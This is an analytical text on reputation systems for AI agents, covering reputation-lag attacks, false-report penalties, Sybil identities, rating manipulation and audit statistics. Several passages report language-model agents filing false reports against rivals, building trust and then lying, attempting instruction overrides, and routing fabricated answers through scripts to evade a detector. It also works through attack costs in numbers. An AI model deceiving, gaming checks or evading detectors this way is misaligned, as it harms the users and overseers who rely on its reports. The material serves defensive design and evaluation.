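An agent that earns trust and then cheats does better if news of its cheating spreads slowly. In an earlier simulation, delay let an attacker cheat each of 400 users separately. In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller analyse the same attack for any score that rises with good acts and falls with bad ones. They compare the attacker's profit with what it would have earned if every user had known everything immediately, and attribute any excess to the delay.

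They prove three results:

- If the score ignores when acts took place, the worst case is an attacker that is honest first, waits for the good news to spread and then cheats. Moving an honest act earlier or a cheat later never lowers its score with any user.
- Once everyone has heard about the honest acts and the attacker has begun to cheat, more frequent communication between users never helps it.
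- Working out whether a given number of cheats is possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

The first result helps with testing, because a designer of such a score can simulate this one order instead of every possible sequence. The third offers limited reassurance, because it concerns an attacker that knows the whole schedule of messages in advance and wants a perfect plan. An attacker that settles for a good enough plan may still do a lot of harm.

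Sirur and Muller suggest, but don't prove, that scores that fade with time would be more resistant. With fading, the attacker would at least lose some of its good record while the news spread, but the delay wouldn't be any shorter.

A cap on open purchases limits losses from the delay only if all the receivers share it. Suppose 20 buyers each allow the same reporter five open purchases, with 4 at risk in each. No buyer can lose more than 20, but the reporter can have 100 lies outstanding, and the group can lose 400. The registry that publishes the score could instead limit each reporter's total open purchases across all buyers.

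### Penalties that grow with each false report

Agents can also abuse the system meant to police them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated environments. In one, marketing agents compete for votes from social media users, in another, chatbots compete for users' preferences, and in the third, fishing companies share a lake. The agents can report one another for breaking rules, and a reported agent may lose its place and all further rewards.

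Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They made others by prompting the model with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly misusing the reports.

When any report led to immediate removal, the trained bad agents filed many false reports against competitors in the two markets, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents reported accurately there out of self-interest, because stopping a company that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else.

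#### A fixed penalty settles at a fixed score

Ye and Steinhardt's remedy is to score each agent's reliability as a reporter. If a small language model has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reliability is

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)},$$

where φ(*f*) is the penalty for false reports. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running total for the accused agent, and the small model investigates when the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is therefore enough to start an investigation, while an agent with a reliability of 0.25 has to report the same target three times.

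With φ(*f*) = *f*, this is a beta score with a slightly generous start. Tripling the weight of each false report, so that φ(*f*) = 3*f*, lowers the score, but an agent that mixes true and false reports still settles at a fixed value. If half of its *n* reports are false, the numerator grows like *n*/2 and the denominator like *n*/2 + 3*n*/2 = 2*n*, so the score tends to 0.25 however many false reports the agent files. In general, with weight *k* and a false share *p*, the score tends to (1 − *p*)/(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).

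Ye and Steinhardt therefore increase the penalty with each false report. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. The total penalty grows with the square of *f*, while the credit for true reports grows only in proportion to *v*, so the score of any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports falls towards zero. The table shows the scores of an agent whose reports are half false.

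| Reports so far | Each false report counts as 1 | Each counts as 3 | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that files all its true reports first, as in the worst case for delayed scores, can then file some false ones without ever falling below its starting score. Out of 100 reports, up to 33 can be false if each false report counts as 1, 14 if each counts as 3, and 5 under escalation. Out of 1,000 reports, the limits are 333, 142 and 17.

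Escalation can also penalize honest agents, because the same formula takes the score to zero for any constant share of rejected reports, including those the small model rejects by mistake. If the model wrongly rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's score falls below 2/3 after a little over 100 reports and reaches about 0.2 after 1,000. Ye and Steinhardt's analysis leaves out errors by the checking model, and their simulations last only 15 rounds, too few to show this decline. A longer-running scheme would have to allow a normal rate of rejections without penalty or let old ones expire.

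If the small model instead confirms a false report, the scheme removes an innocent agent and raises the liar's score.

#### What the simulations found

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents while sparing good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. The following are the results with the trained bad agents, averaged over eight runs:

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
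|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing reporters whose reports failed the check gave the most erratic results. In the chatbot market with trained bad agents, it did worse than chance because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. But when the prompt openly told the bad agents to misuse reports, removal scored 6.83 in that market, compared with 1.83 for the escalating score. Removal works well against agents that constantly file false reports because each false report is a chance to remove them, whereas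 the escalating score only makes other agents stop listening to them.

Small differences in these figures may be due to chance. The escalating score got 2.76 in the social media market, but 3.40 in a separate test of the penalty weight that used the same weight of 3 and four runs per setting. In the chatbot market, bad agents prompted to win at all costs produced scores of 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 at weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, with no clear trend. Escalation's consistency across settings is stronger evidence for it than any one comparison.

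The agents in these simulations didn't patiently build up trust before abusing it. The bound of five false reports in 100 covers that strategy, but only when one agent acts alone and the checker makes no mistakes.

### Judging the current report as well as the record

A reputation score falls only after a lie, while a check on the current report can flag the lie before the receiver acts. Suppose a quick check flags 60 percent of false recommendations and 5 percent of true ones. If the reporter's record suggests a recommendation has a 0.95 chance of being true, a flag lowers that chance to 0.61 and the receiver declines to buy.

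But a good enough record overrides the flag. With a record of 0.99, Bayes' rule gives a flagged recommendation a 0.89 chance of being right, so the buyer goes ahead. Flagged lies therefore succeed when they come from the most trusted agents. The buyer's mistake is treating a record of 0.99 as a 0.99 chance that the next report is true, even though the agent may have changed its strategy. In this example, the buyer should cap the record at about 0.98. The fading score from the start of this section stays below that cap because its maximum is 0.92.

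MiniRep, which Zhang and colleagues built for language-model agents that answer the same question, combines each agent's past record with checks on its current answer. Before the vote, it rates each answer by how well it agrees with the others and by how a small language model rates its content. It also looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. It then adjusts the weight each agent has earned in the past, and seven of the ten agents vote. An agent that triggers an alarm is also restricted for the next three tasks.

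Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with three hostile agents out of ten, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. They varied the attack, the mix of models and which agents were hostile, which gave 112 conditions per dataset. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, MiniRep averaged 61.95 percent correct under attack. The best of seven other methods, a vote weighted by the beta score, averaged 54.37 percent. MiniRep beat all seven in 84 of the 112 conditions.

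Most of this lead had little to do with the attacks, since MiniRep was 7.50 points ahead of the best alternative without any hostile agents and 7.58 points ahead under attack. It seems to combine answers to mathematics problems better than the other methods, perhaps because, unlike them, it also uses a second model's opinion of each answer before the vote.

The advantage was also uneven. MiniRep won 55 of the 56 MATH conditions in which at least seven of the ten agents used strong models, but only 29 of the other 56. On the other datasets the results were mixed:

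- In labelling the emotions in a text, it gave more exactly correct answers under attack (21.16 percent against 19.59) but did slightly worse on a measure that gives partial credit (33.94 against 34.87).
- In programming, it was 0.23 points ahead under attack and 1.75 points behind without one.

The most direct evidence on agents that earn trust and then lie comes from eight programming conditions in which the hostile agents behaved well at first. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost one by three points. Its wins were by one to three points, or one to three more correct programs out of 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance, so these results don't establish that MiniRep handles such agents better.

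The experiments also left out the debate, in which agents could influence one another before voting, and assumed that the system has accurate information about which agents run on the same model.

### Attackers that act at random times

The robots described earlier trust a neighbour whose trust observations average at least 0.5. An attacker that behaves well most of the time can pass this test forever. Suppose observations average 0.8 when a neighbour behaves well and 0.3 when it attacks. If it attacks in one round out of four, its average is 0.675, which is still above the threshold.

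Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbours. Each robot adds up the observations of every neighbour and finds the one with the highest total. It then trusts all neighbours whose totals are within a certain gap of the highest. The allowed gap grows with the number of rounds *n*, for example as

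$$\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)\,n\ln n},$$

where ε is a small positive number.

This growth rate separates noise from attacks. The totals of two honest neighbours typically drift apart by chance only in proportion to √*n*, so the allowed gap eventually covers the difference. The total of an agent that attacks at a steady rate falls behind in proportion to *n* and eventually drops out of the allowed range.

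Excluding a neighbour that attacks only occasionally can take a long time. With ε = 0.1 and the averages above, a neighbour that attacks in every round loses 0.5 per round and on average leaves the allowed range after about 11 rounds. One that attacks a quarter of the time loses 0.125 per round and takes about 430 rounds, during which it attacks about 107 times. So attacking less often lets it carry out almost ten times as many attacks before the others exclude it.

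Akgün and colleagues prove that, with probability one, there comes a time after which every honest robot classifies all its neighbours correctly. The attackers may choose when to strike based on their own past attacks, and they may coordinate. The proof requires the following:

- The honest robots form a connected network.
- Observations of honest neighbours all have the same average, and those of an attacking neighbour have a lower one.
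- The expected number of attacks grows fast enough for the attacker's total to fall behind by clearly more than the noise.

The honest robots also eventually agree on a single value. That value can fall outside the range of their starting values, because the attackers influence it before the honest robots exclude them. All the classifications become correct at a random time, and the robots cannot detect when this has happened.

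The third condition allows attacks to become rarer, as long as they don't do so too quickly. An attacker that strikes in round *n* with probability 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup> is still certain to be found out, but with probability 1/*n*<sup>0.6</sup> the guarantee no longer applies. The rarer attacker would strike about 98 times in 10,000 rounds and fall behind by about 49 on average, while the allowed gap by then would be 318. The other robots would keep trusting it, and the only limits on its influence would be the largest value a robot may send and the most weight a robot gives any one neighbour.

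## Handling false identities and liars who coordinate

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a single account. They weaken when one party opens many accounts (*Sybil identities*) or replaces an account with a bad reputation with a new one (*whitewashing*).

A liar with ten accounts multiplies every per-reporter limit by ten, so the earlier cap of 40 on the loss from any one reporter becomes 400. Whitewashing, which means returning under a new name, cancels the penalties. In an earlier example, expulsion cost a reporter 19 in future income. If the reporter can return in the next round on the same terms, it loses nothing, and even certain detection won't deter it.

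Whitewashing also means that a liar never has to use an account with a lower reputation score than a new one. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalty, one rejected report lowers a newcomer's reliability from 0.67 to 0.33. A liar that opens a new account for each false report always has a reliability of 0.67, which is enough to start an investigation, and the penalty never escalates.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

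A community can discourage whitewashing by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

In our example, the dues could be a number of rounds in which a newcomer earns nothing. An established reporter earns 1 per round, has a discount factor of 0.95 and gains 2 from a lie. If checks catch half the lies, the reporter must lose at least 4 by starting again to be deterred from lying, which takes five rounds of dues. An honest newcomer goes through the same five rounds and gives up about 4.5 of the 20 that its future earnings are worth. The dues must rise as checks catch fewer lies. If checks catch only a fifth, the dues are 15 rounds and an honest newcomer gives up more than half of its future earnings.

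Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. Their model has a large number of players who meet at random, live for a finite time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, a community could deter cheating by threatening to end all cooperation after a single betrayal. But because players sometimes betray others by mistake, the community would soon have to carry out the threat.

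The solution is to give each participant one free, irreplaceable name per community. Prost (2026) reports in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that Friedman and Resnick showed how to do this with standard cryptography. Someone still has to make sure that nobody gets a second name. Prost also cites Douceur's result that Sybil attacks can't be prevented without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

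### Which scores can resist false accounts

Without such an authority, resistance to false accounts depends on the choice of reputation function. A function is *symmetric* if it uses only the pattern of who rated whom and ignores which account is which. It is *sybilproof* if nobody can improve their reputation by adding false accounts. According to Prost, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof but that some asymmetric ones are.

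An attacker can create a false account for every real one and have the false accounts rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The copy of the most trusted agent then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. This applies to any score that counts everybody's feedback equally, including the beta score when used that way.

A receiver can tell the real network from an attacker's copy because it knows which account is its own. If it trusts only agents it can reach through its own dealings, an isolated copy gets no trust. The attacker then has to connect its false accounts to agents the receiver already trusts, and the designer can try to make those connections hard to form.

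### A public registry for agent feedback

ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries in which software agents have identities and collect feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registry entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 until May 13. It reports about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Only 3 to 15 percent of the agents, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

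Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account. At least 98.7 percent of the feedback on each chain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. The registry's designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect receivers to choose whose ratings to count, but the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

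Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers that shared an original funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

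Accounts with the same funder may still have different owners, since strangers could have received their first money from the same exchange. But accounts in the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which supports the suspicion of shared ownership. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

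#### One rating can set the average

The registry accepts values up to 10<sup>38</sup> in size, and its built-in summary is a plain average. To move an average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

$$(n+1)\tau-nm.$$

For an agent with 100 ratings that average 20, a single rating of 7,090 (101 × 90 − 100 × 20) raises the average to 90. A single rating can also lower a rival's average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

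If the registry caps ratings at 100, the attacker has to submit more of them. The number is

$$n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau},$$

rounded up, which is 700 in the example. At the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating, they cost $1.89. Most agents are much easier targets because they have so little feedback. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed just one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

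Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, along with other safeguards. A median keeps a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but it can be easier for an attacker with many accounts to manipulate. If all 100 honest ratings are below 90, an attacker can set the median to 100 with 101 ratings of 100, compared with the 700 needed to raise the capped average to 90.

Another recommended defense is to tie each rating to a payment or a completed task. Requiring proof of payment would make it more expensive to slander a rival, because the attacker would have to pay the rival first. It would do little against self-praise, because an attacker that pays its own agent gets the money back and loses only the fees.

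### Ratings that follow payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses false identities and coordinated lying by counting only payments that connect to the buyer's own spending. It uses records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically.

To rate a new provider for a particular buyer, Anduin follows three steps:

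1. It lists the providers that the buyer already pays, called *known providers*.
2. It finds the other customers of those providers, called *co-users*.
3. It looks at how much the co-users pay the new provider.

Trust flows from the buyer through a known provider and a co-user to the new provider. Each link can carry only as much trust as the amount paid, which in the main tests is the total over 90 days.

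For example, a buyer has paid $4 to a known provider. One co-user has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The strictest of Anduin's three versions rates the new provider by the total that can flow at once, which the buyer's $4 limits to 4. The second version lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately, so the rating is 4 + 1 = 5. The third multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users and lets them share the resulting $8, so the rating is 8.

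#### Why false accounts don't help

The main theorem is that an attacker who spends *m* dollars outside its own accounts can raise its provider's rating to at most *m*, in any of the three versions and with any number of accounts.

The attacker can make its false customers pay its own provider as much as it likes, since it gets the money back. But those customers count as co-users only if they have also paid one of the buyer's known providers, and the attacker can't recover that money. If no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, everything that flows to it has to pass through those outside payments, so its rating can't exceed their total, *m*. Splitting a $100 outside payment among a thousand false customers doesn't raise this limit.

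This equality depends on counting plain dollars. Another variant of Anduin uses the logarithm of 1 plus the amount paid, which makes splitting profitable. If the buyer has spent at least $100 at the known provider, $100 from one false customer counts as about 4.6, while $100 split among 100 false customers counts as about 69. The bound of *m* still holds, but the number of identities matters again.

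Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later started paying a new provider. With payments and fees counted in dollars, the third version gave first place to the provider the buyer chose in 22.8 percent of cases, compared with 23.2 percent for simply counting co-users. An attacker would have to spend $358 to reach first place for all 813 buyers if the system counted co-users, but $8,259 under the third version, about 20 percent of what those buyers had spent. Reaching first place for only the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3 percent of that buyer's spending.

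#### When a known provider is dishonest

The proof assumes that anyone can open accounts and move money between them for a small fee, and that money paid to outsiders is lost. The first assumption favors the attacker, so it makes the theorem stronger. The second is less safe, because the attacker gets a real service in return for the money. If the attacker needs the service anyway or can resell it, its net cost is less than *m*.

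The second assumption, that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers, matters more. An attacker could run a cheap, honest service, wait until the buyer has paid it $5, and then have 100 false customers each pay $5 to that service and $5 to the attacker's new provider. The attacker receives all these payments, so it loses only the fees, which total $3.40 for 200 payments at the average of 1.7 cents. The new provider's rating rises to 500 in the second and third versions, which would have cost $500 through honest known providers.

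The strictest version resists false customers much better, because they all share the buyer's single $5 and can together add only 5 to the rating. But it often gave several providers the same top score, and it never ranked the right provider first for more than 5.4 percent of buyers. A designer who chooses one of the more accurate versions therefore depends on every known provider being honest.

That requirement is demanding, since any payment, including a trial purchase, makes a provider known. In the data, 51 percent of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. A designer could treat a provider as known only if the buyer has paid it repeatedly or checked its work, but buyers could then reach fewer new providers. This also wouldn't stop an attacker that patiently provides good service first.

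The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service, but customers who were cheated have also paid. If five co-users each lose $20 to a fraudulent provider, and the buyer and the co-users have each spent at least $20 at a shared provider, the fraudulent provider gains $100 in cash and, under the second version, 100 in rating. Anduin has no negative ratings to correct this, although customers who never return will eventually drop out of the 90-day record.

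Finally, the theorem limits a provider's rating, not the buyer's loss. Our buyer could limit its loss by never risking more on a new provider than that provider's rating. An attacker would then have to spend at least as much as it could take from that buyer. But one payment counts for every buyer that uses the same known provider. If 100 buyers have each spent $50 there, a false customer that pays $50 gives the attacker's provider a rating of 50 with all of them. The attacker could then take $5,000 in total. To prevent this, the buyers would have to share one cap.

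### Groups that shift the benchmark

Liars can also coordinate without any false accounts. If a system judges reporters by their agreement with the consensus, a large enough group of liars can shift the consensus and make honest reporters look unreliable.

For instance, suppose ten reporters rate an item whose true quality is 80, and the system scores each reporter by how far their rating is from the average. If six honestly report 80 and four agree to report 20, the average is 56. The honest reporters are off by 24 and the liars by 36, so the honest reporters still score better, but the estimate is badly wrong. With six liars, the average falls to 44, which is closer to the liars' rating, so the system will give them more weight on the next item.

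Liars who coordinate can outnumber the honest reporters on a single item without being a majority overall. Thirty liars are only 3 percent of 1,000 reporters, but if they all rate an item that only 20 others rate, they are the majority on that item.

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, tries to make this harder. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The program publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a reputation for each rater. They model the rating that rater *i* gives note *j* as

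$$r_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\rho_i\beta_j+\gamma_i\delta_j+\text{noise}.$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, α<sub>i</sub> is the rater's generosity and β<sub>j</sub> is the note's quality. The product γ<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>j</sub> measures how well the note fits the rater's political views. The new term, ρ<sub>i</sub>, measures how closely the rater's scores follow quality after the model removes the effect of politics. Raters with a higher ρ<sub>i</sub> have more influence on the estimate of β<sub>j</sub>.

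The model has no outside evidence of quality, so it estimates β<sub>j</sub> from the same ratings. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated groups can therefore shift the benchmark that determines everyone's reputation. They also note that an attacker could build a high ρ<sub>i</sub> with honest ratings and then use it on a few targets.

The test used 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Uncoordinated bad raters, who voted by party, at random or always "helpful", were easy to spot, with an average ρ<sub>i</sub> about half that of honest raters. Coordinated attacks, in which 100 groups of 10 to 80 like-minded raters gave the lowest score to good notes from the other side, were harder to stop. The reputation term reduced the squared shift in the targets' estimated quality by 8 to 39 percent, depending on group size. With the largest groups, a typical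 target's estimated quality still shifted by about 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 without the term.

Overall statistics may not reveal a coordinated attack. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated raters who suppressed only helpful notes from one side. When these raters made up more than about 20 percent of all raters, the share of targeted notes published fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent, while other notes were largely unaffected. Designers should therefore compare results across topics and groups. Requiring agreement between opposing camps isn't a complete defense either, because coordinated accounts can fake it. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found this before X introduced countermeasures.

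### Agents that share a model

Agents with different owners can give the same wrong answer without coordinating if they run on the same language model. The usual argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently, and copies of one model don't meet that assumption.

Our buyer hears ten agents call an item good, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If half of all items are good and the agents judge independently, the odds that this one is good are 4<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about a million to 1. If all ten agents repeat one model's judgment, the odds are 4 to 1. That is a 0.8 chance that the item is good, at which the buyer only breaks even.

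This matters even if the buyer isn't sure that the agents are copies. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share one judgment, and a 90 percent chance that they are independent, the probability that the item is good is about 0.90. Adding more agents pushes that probability back towards 0.8, because unanimous agreement among independent agents becomes so unlikely that shared judgment is the better explanation.

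Different models can also share errors. For estimates that are averaged, *n* equally accurate reports whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With the correlation of 0.77 found earlier among three companies' forecasting models, ten reports are worth about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, in the typical range for human forecasters, they are worth about 3.6.

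A liar can also exploit agents that share a model, because a misleading document that fools one copy will probably fool the others. The receiver could count all agents on one model as a single source, much as MiniRep limits the influence of such groups. But the receiver would need to know which model each agent uses, and in an open market an owner could misstate this.

### What each remedy assumes

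The 700 capped ratings from the registry example allow a rough comparison of the remedies against false accounts. Each row assumes the attacker is promoting its own agent.

| Remedy | What the attacker needs | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fees only | $1.89 | Nothing worth more than the fees is at stake |
| $1 per identity, one rating each | About $700 | The attacker gains less than this, and honest newcomers can afford to join |
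| Proof of payment | The fees, since the payments come back | The rated agent isn't the payer's own |
| Payments linked to the buyer's own providers | $1 at an honest known provider per point of rating | Known providers are honest, and payment reflects good service |
| One rating per group | 700 groups that look unrelated | The designer can tell which accounts belong together |
| 30 minutes of human time per rating | 350 hours with one account, or half an hour with 700 | Identities are costly, and honest reporters work at human speed |

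An identity fee is the simplest remedy, but it works like dues. In the example with dues, the fee would have to be at least 4, which is four rounds of an honest reporter's income. A deposit that the scheme returns after a long good record would be easier on honest newcomers, but also on liars that the checks never catch. No fixed fee is right for every deal, so Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. A fee also makes the Influence Limiter's limit on identities believable, and so keeps down the log(*n*/*c*) loss that comes with its protection.

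Payment-backed ratings let honest newcomers join without a fee but make it harder for them to start trading. A new provider has no rating until a co-user tries it, and a new buyer has no known providers to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of providers. Every later rating then depends on the providers chosen by whoever runs that list.

Capping the contribution of each group of accounts depends on detecting which accounts belong together. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by their original funder or by a verified identity. Grouping by funder makes honest strangers with a common funder share one cap, and an attacker that knows the rule can fund its accounts from separate sources. The rule is therefore likely to work better on past data than on attackers who have had time to adapt.

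Limits on human time rely on people reading slowly. Prost cites an average of 238 words per minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes about 29 minutes. A review submitted five minutes after the reviewer opened the paper can't come from reading it. But the limit applies to each account, so an attacker with six accounts can submit a review every five minutes without breaking it. Prost therefore treats such limits as effective only if identities are hard to obtain. The limits also make little sense for software agents, because an honest agent may have read the paper in seconds.

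Identity fees and time limits do much less against real people or companies that coordinate, because each member of the group can pay the fee and put in the time. The group still has to pay, but its members can split the bill. A group limit can work if the members' ratings reveal their connection, but honest reporters who independently notice the same fault will also agree. The receiver needs evidence from outside the group, such as an inspection of the item, to tell coordination from honest agreement.

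## Testing a claimed guarantee and estimating the lies that were missed

The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on conditions that may not hold in a real market, so someone has to test them there. An evaluator can do this in five steps:

1. Write out the guarantee in full, including how it measures loss, how long it lasts and what it assumes.
2. Measure each assumption in the system that will actually run.
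3. Plant known lies and count how many the checks catch.
4. Let agents that know the rules try to beat them.
5. Keep measuring after launch, because the agents and the stakes will change.

The cap on our buyer's exposure, for example, guarantees that a reporter costs the buyer at most 40 in money, counted from the reporter's first lie until the buyer stops dealing with it. This assumes that the buyer makes one purchase per round, loses at most 4 on each and learns the outcome after ten rounds. The table shows how to measure these assumptions and what happens when one fails.

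| Assumption | How to measure it | Example of a failure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase loses at most 4 | Largest loss so far, including repairs and delays | A bad item costs 10 | 100 |
| Bad items fail within ten rounds | Failure dates of items known to be bad | They take 20 rounds | 80 |
| The buyer discovers every lie | Planted lies | It discovers half | 44 on average, with no upper limit |
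| Each party has one account | Identity checks | A liar has five | 200 |

### Random audits

Suppose the evaluator picks 300 reports at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no lies. If a share *u* of all reports were false, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *u*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when

$$u = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099,$$

so the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the lie rate is below about 1 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A common shortcut is the *rule of three*, which puts the limit at 3/*n* after *n* clean results. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

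If a perfect audit of 300 reports finds no lies, the upper limit on the rate of lying is 1 percent. Finding one lie would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. If the audit finds none but catches only half of the lies it examines, the limit is about 2 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was. A clean audit gives no limit for lies that leave no evidence.

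The buyer needs more audits when a bad purchase costs more. At a cost of 4, our buyer breaks even when 20 percent of recommendations are false, so 14 clean audits are enough to show that a reporter is probably worth following. At a cost of 19, the break-even rate would be 5 percent and the buyer would need 59 clean audits, or 119 if audits caught only half the lies.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 audited reports were about large deals, the limit for large deals is 9.5 percent. A reporter that lies only about large deals could easily pass such an audit, so the evaluator should audit them more often and calculate a separate limit for them.

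These limits assume that the reporter can't predict which reports the evaluator will pick. They also apply only to the period sampled, so an agent that is still building up trust can pass every audit honestly and lie later.

An evaluator that finds some lies will want to know where they concentrate, but if it compares enough topics, models and deal sizes, one of them will have a high lie rate by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this when they look for patterns in language models' errors. They compare the error rates of examples with and without each property, such as a long input. They then shuffle the property labels to see how large a difference can arise by chance, and report only patterns that pass a threshold based on those shuffles. At their sample sizes, this method rarely confirmed a pattern when errors were 5 to 15 percentage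 points more likely in one group, so an evaluator that finds no concentration of lies with such a test shouldn't conclude that there is none.

### Planted lies

An evaluator can estimate what share of lies a check catches by planting false reports. If it plants 50 and the check catches 30, the detection probability for lies like these is about 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.72.

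The width of this interval can change the buyer's decision. In the record from the first section, the checks flagged 10 of 100 recommendations. Dividing that share by the estimated catch rate of 0.6 gives a false share of 17 percent, below the buyer's limit of 20 percent, but dividing by 0.46, the low end of the interval, gives 22 percent, above the limit. If the evaluator had planted 200 lies and the checks had caught 120, the low end would be 0.53, which gives a false share of 19 percent. The buyer could then continue, ignoring the uncertainty in the number of flags.

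A larger problem is that the estimate covers only the kinds of lies that were planted. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for answers that an agent made up instead of computing. To test it, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had already cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which a script had written the answer.

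An evaluator who planted only answers without a source would estimate the detection probability at 95 percent. The actual probability would be about 50 percent if half of the real fabrications went through scripts, and about 4 percent if all of them did. An agent that knew how the detector worked could use a script for every fabrication.

The evaluator therefore also needs attackers that choose their own lies. They should know the rules, see their scores after each attempt, and earn something for every false report that gets through. They should be able to open several accounts, coordinate, and build up trust before they lie. The test should include clumsy attackers too, since the language-model merchants that tried to exploit Yang and colleagues' complaint threshold did over ten times as much harm as a perfectly rational liar would have. If the attackers cause a loss above the stated bound,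 at least one assumption has failed, but a loss within the bound may only mean that they haven't found the weakness yet.

### Two independent checks

The evaluator can also estimate how many real lies escaped by comparing two checks of the same reports. Suppose one check flags 40 false claims, the other flags 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second check caught 20 of the 40 lies that the first one found, or half. If the checks are independent, it also caught about half of all the lies, so there are about 60 in total:

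$$\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60.$$

Together the checks found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different lies, so they missed about ten of an estimated 60. This estimate comes from the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*, a form of *capture-recapture*. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections by two independent reviewers.

According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found (here 20, 10 and 20). If nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, the paper's own estimators can replace this method, but they require data from several inspected items.

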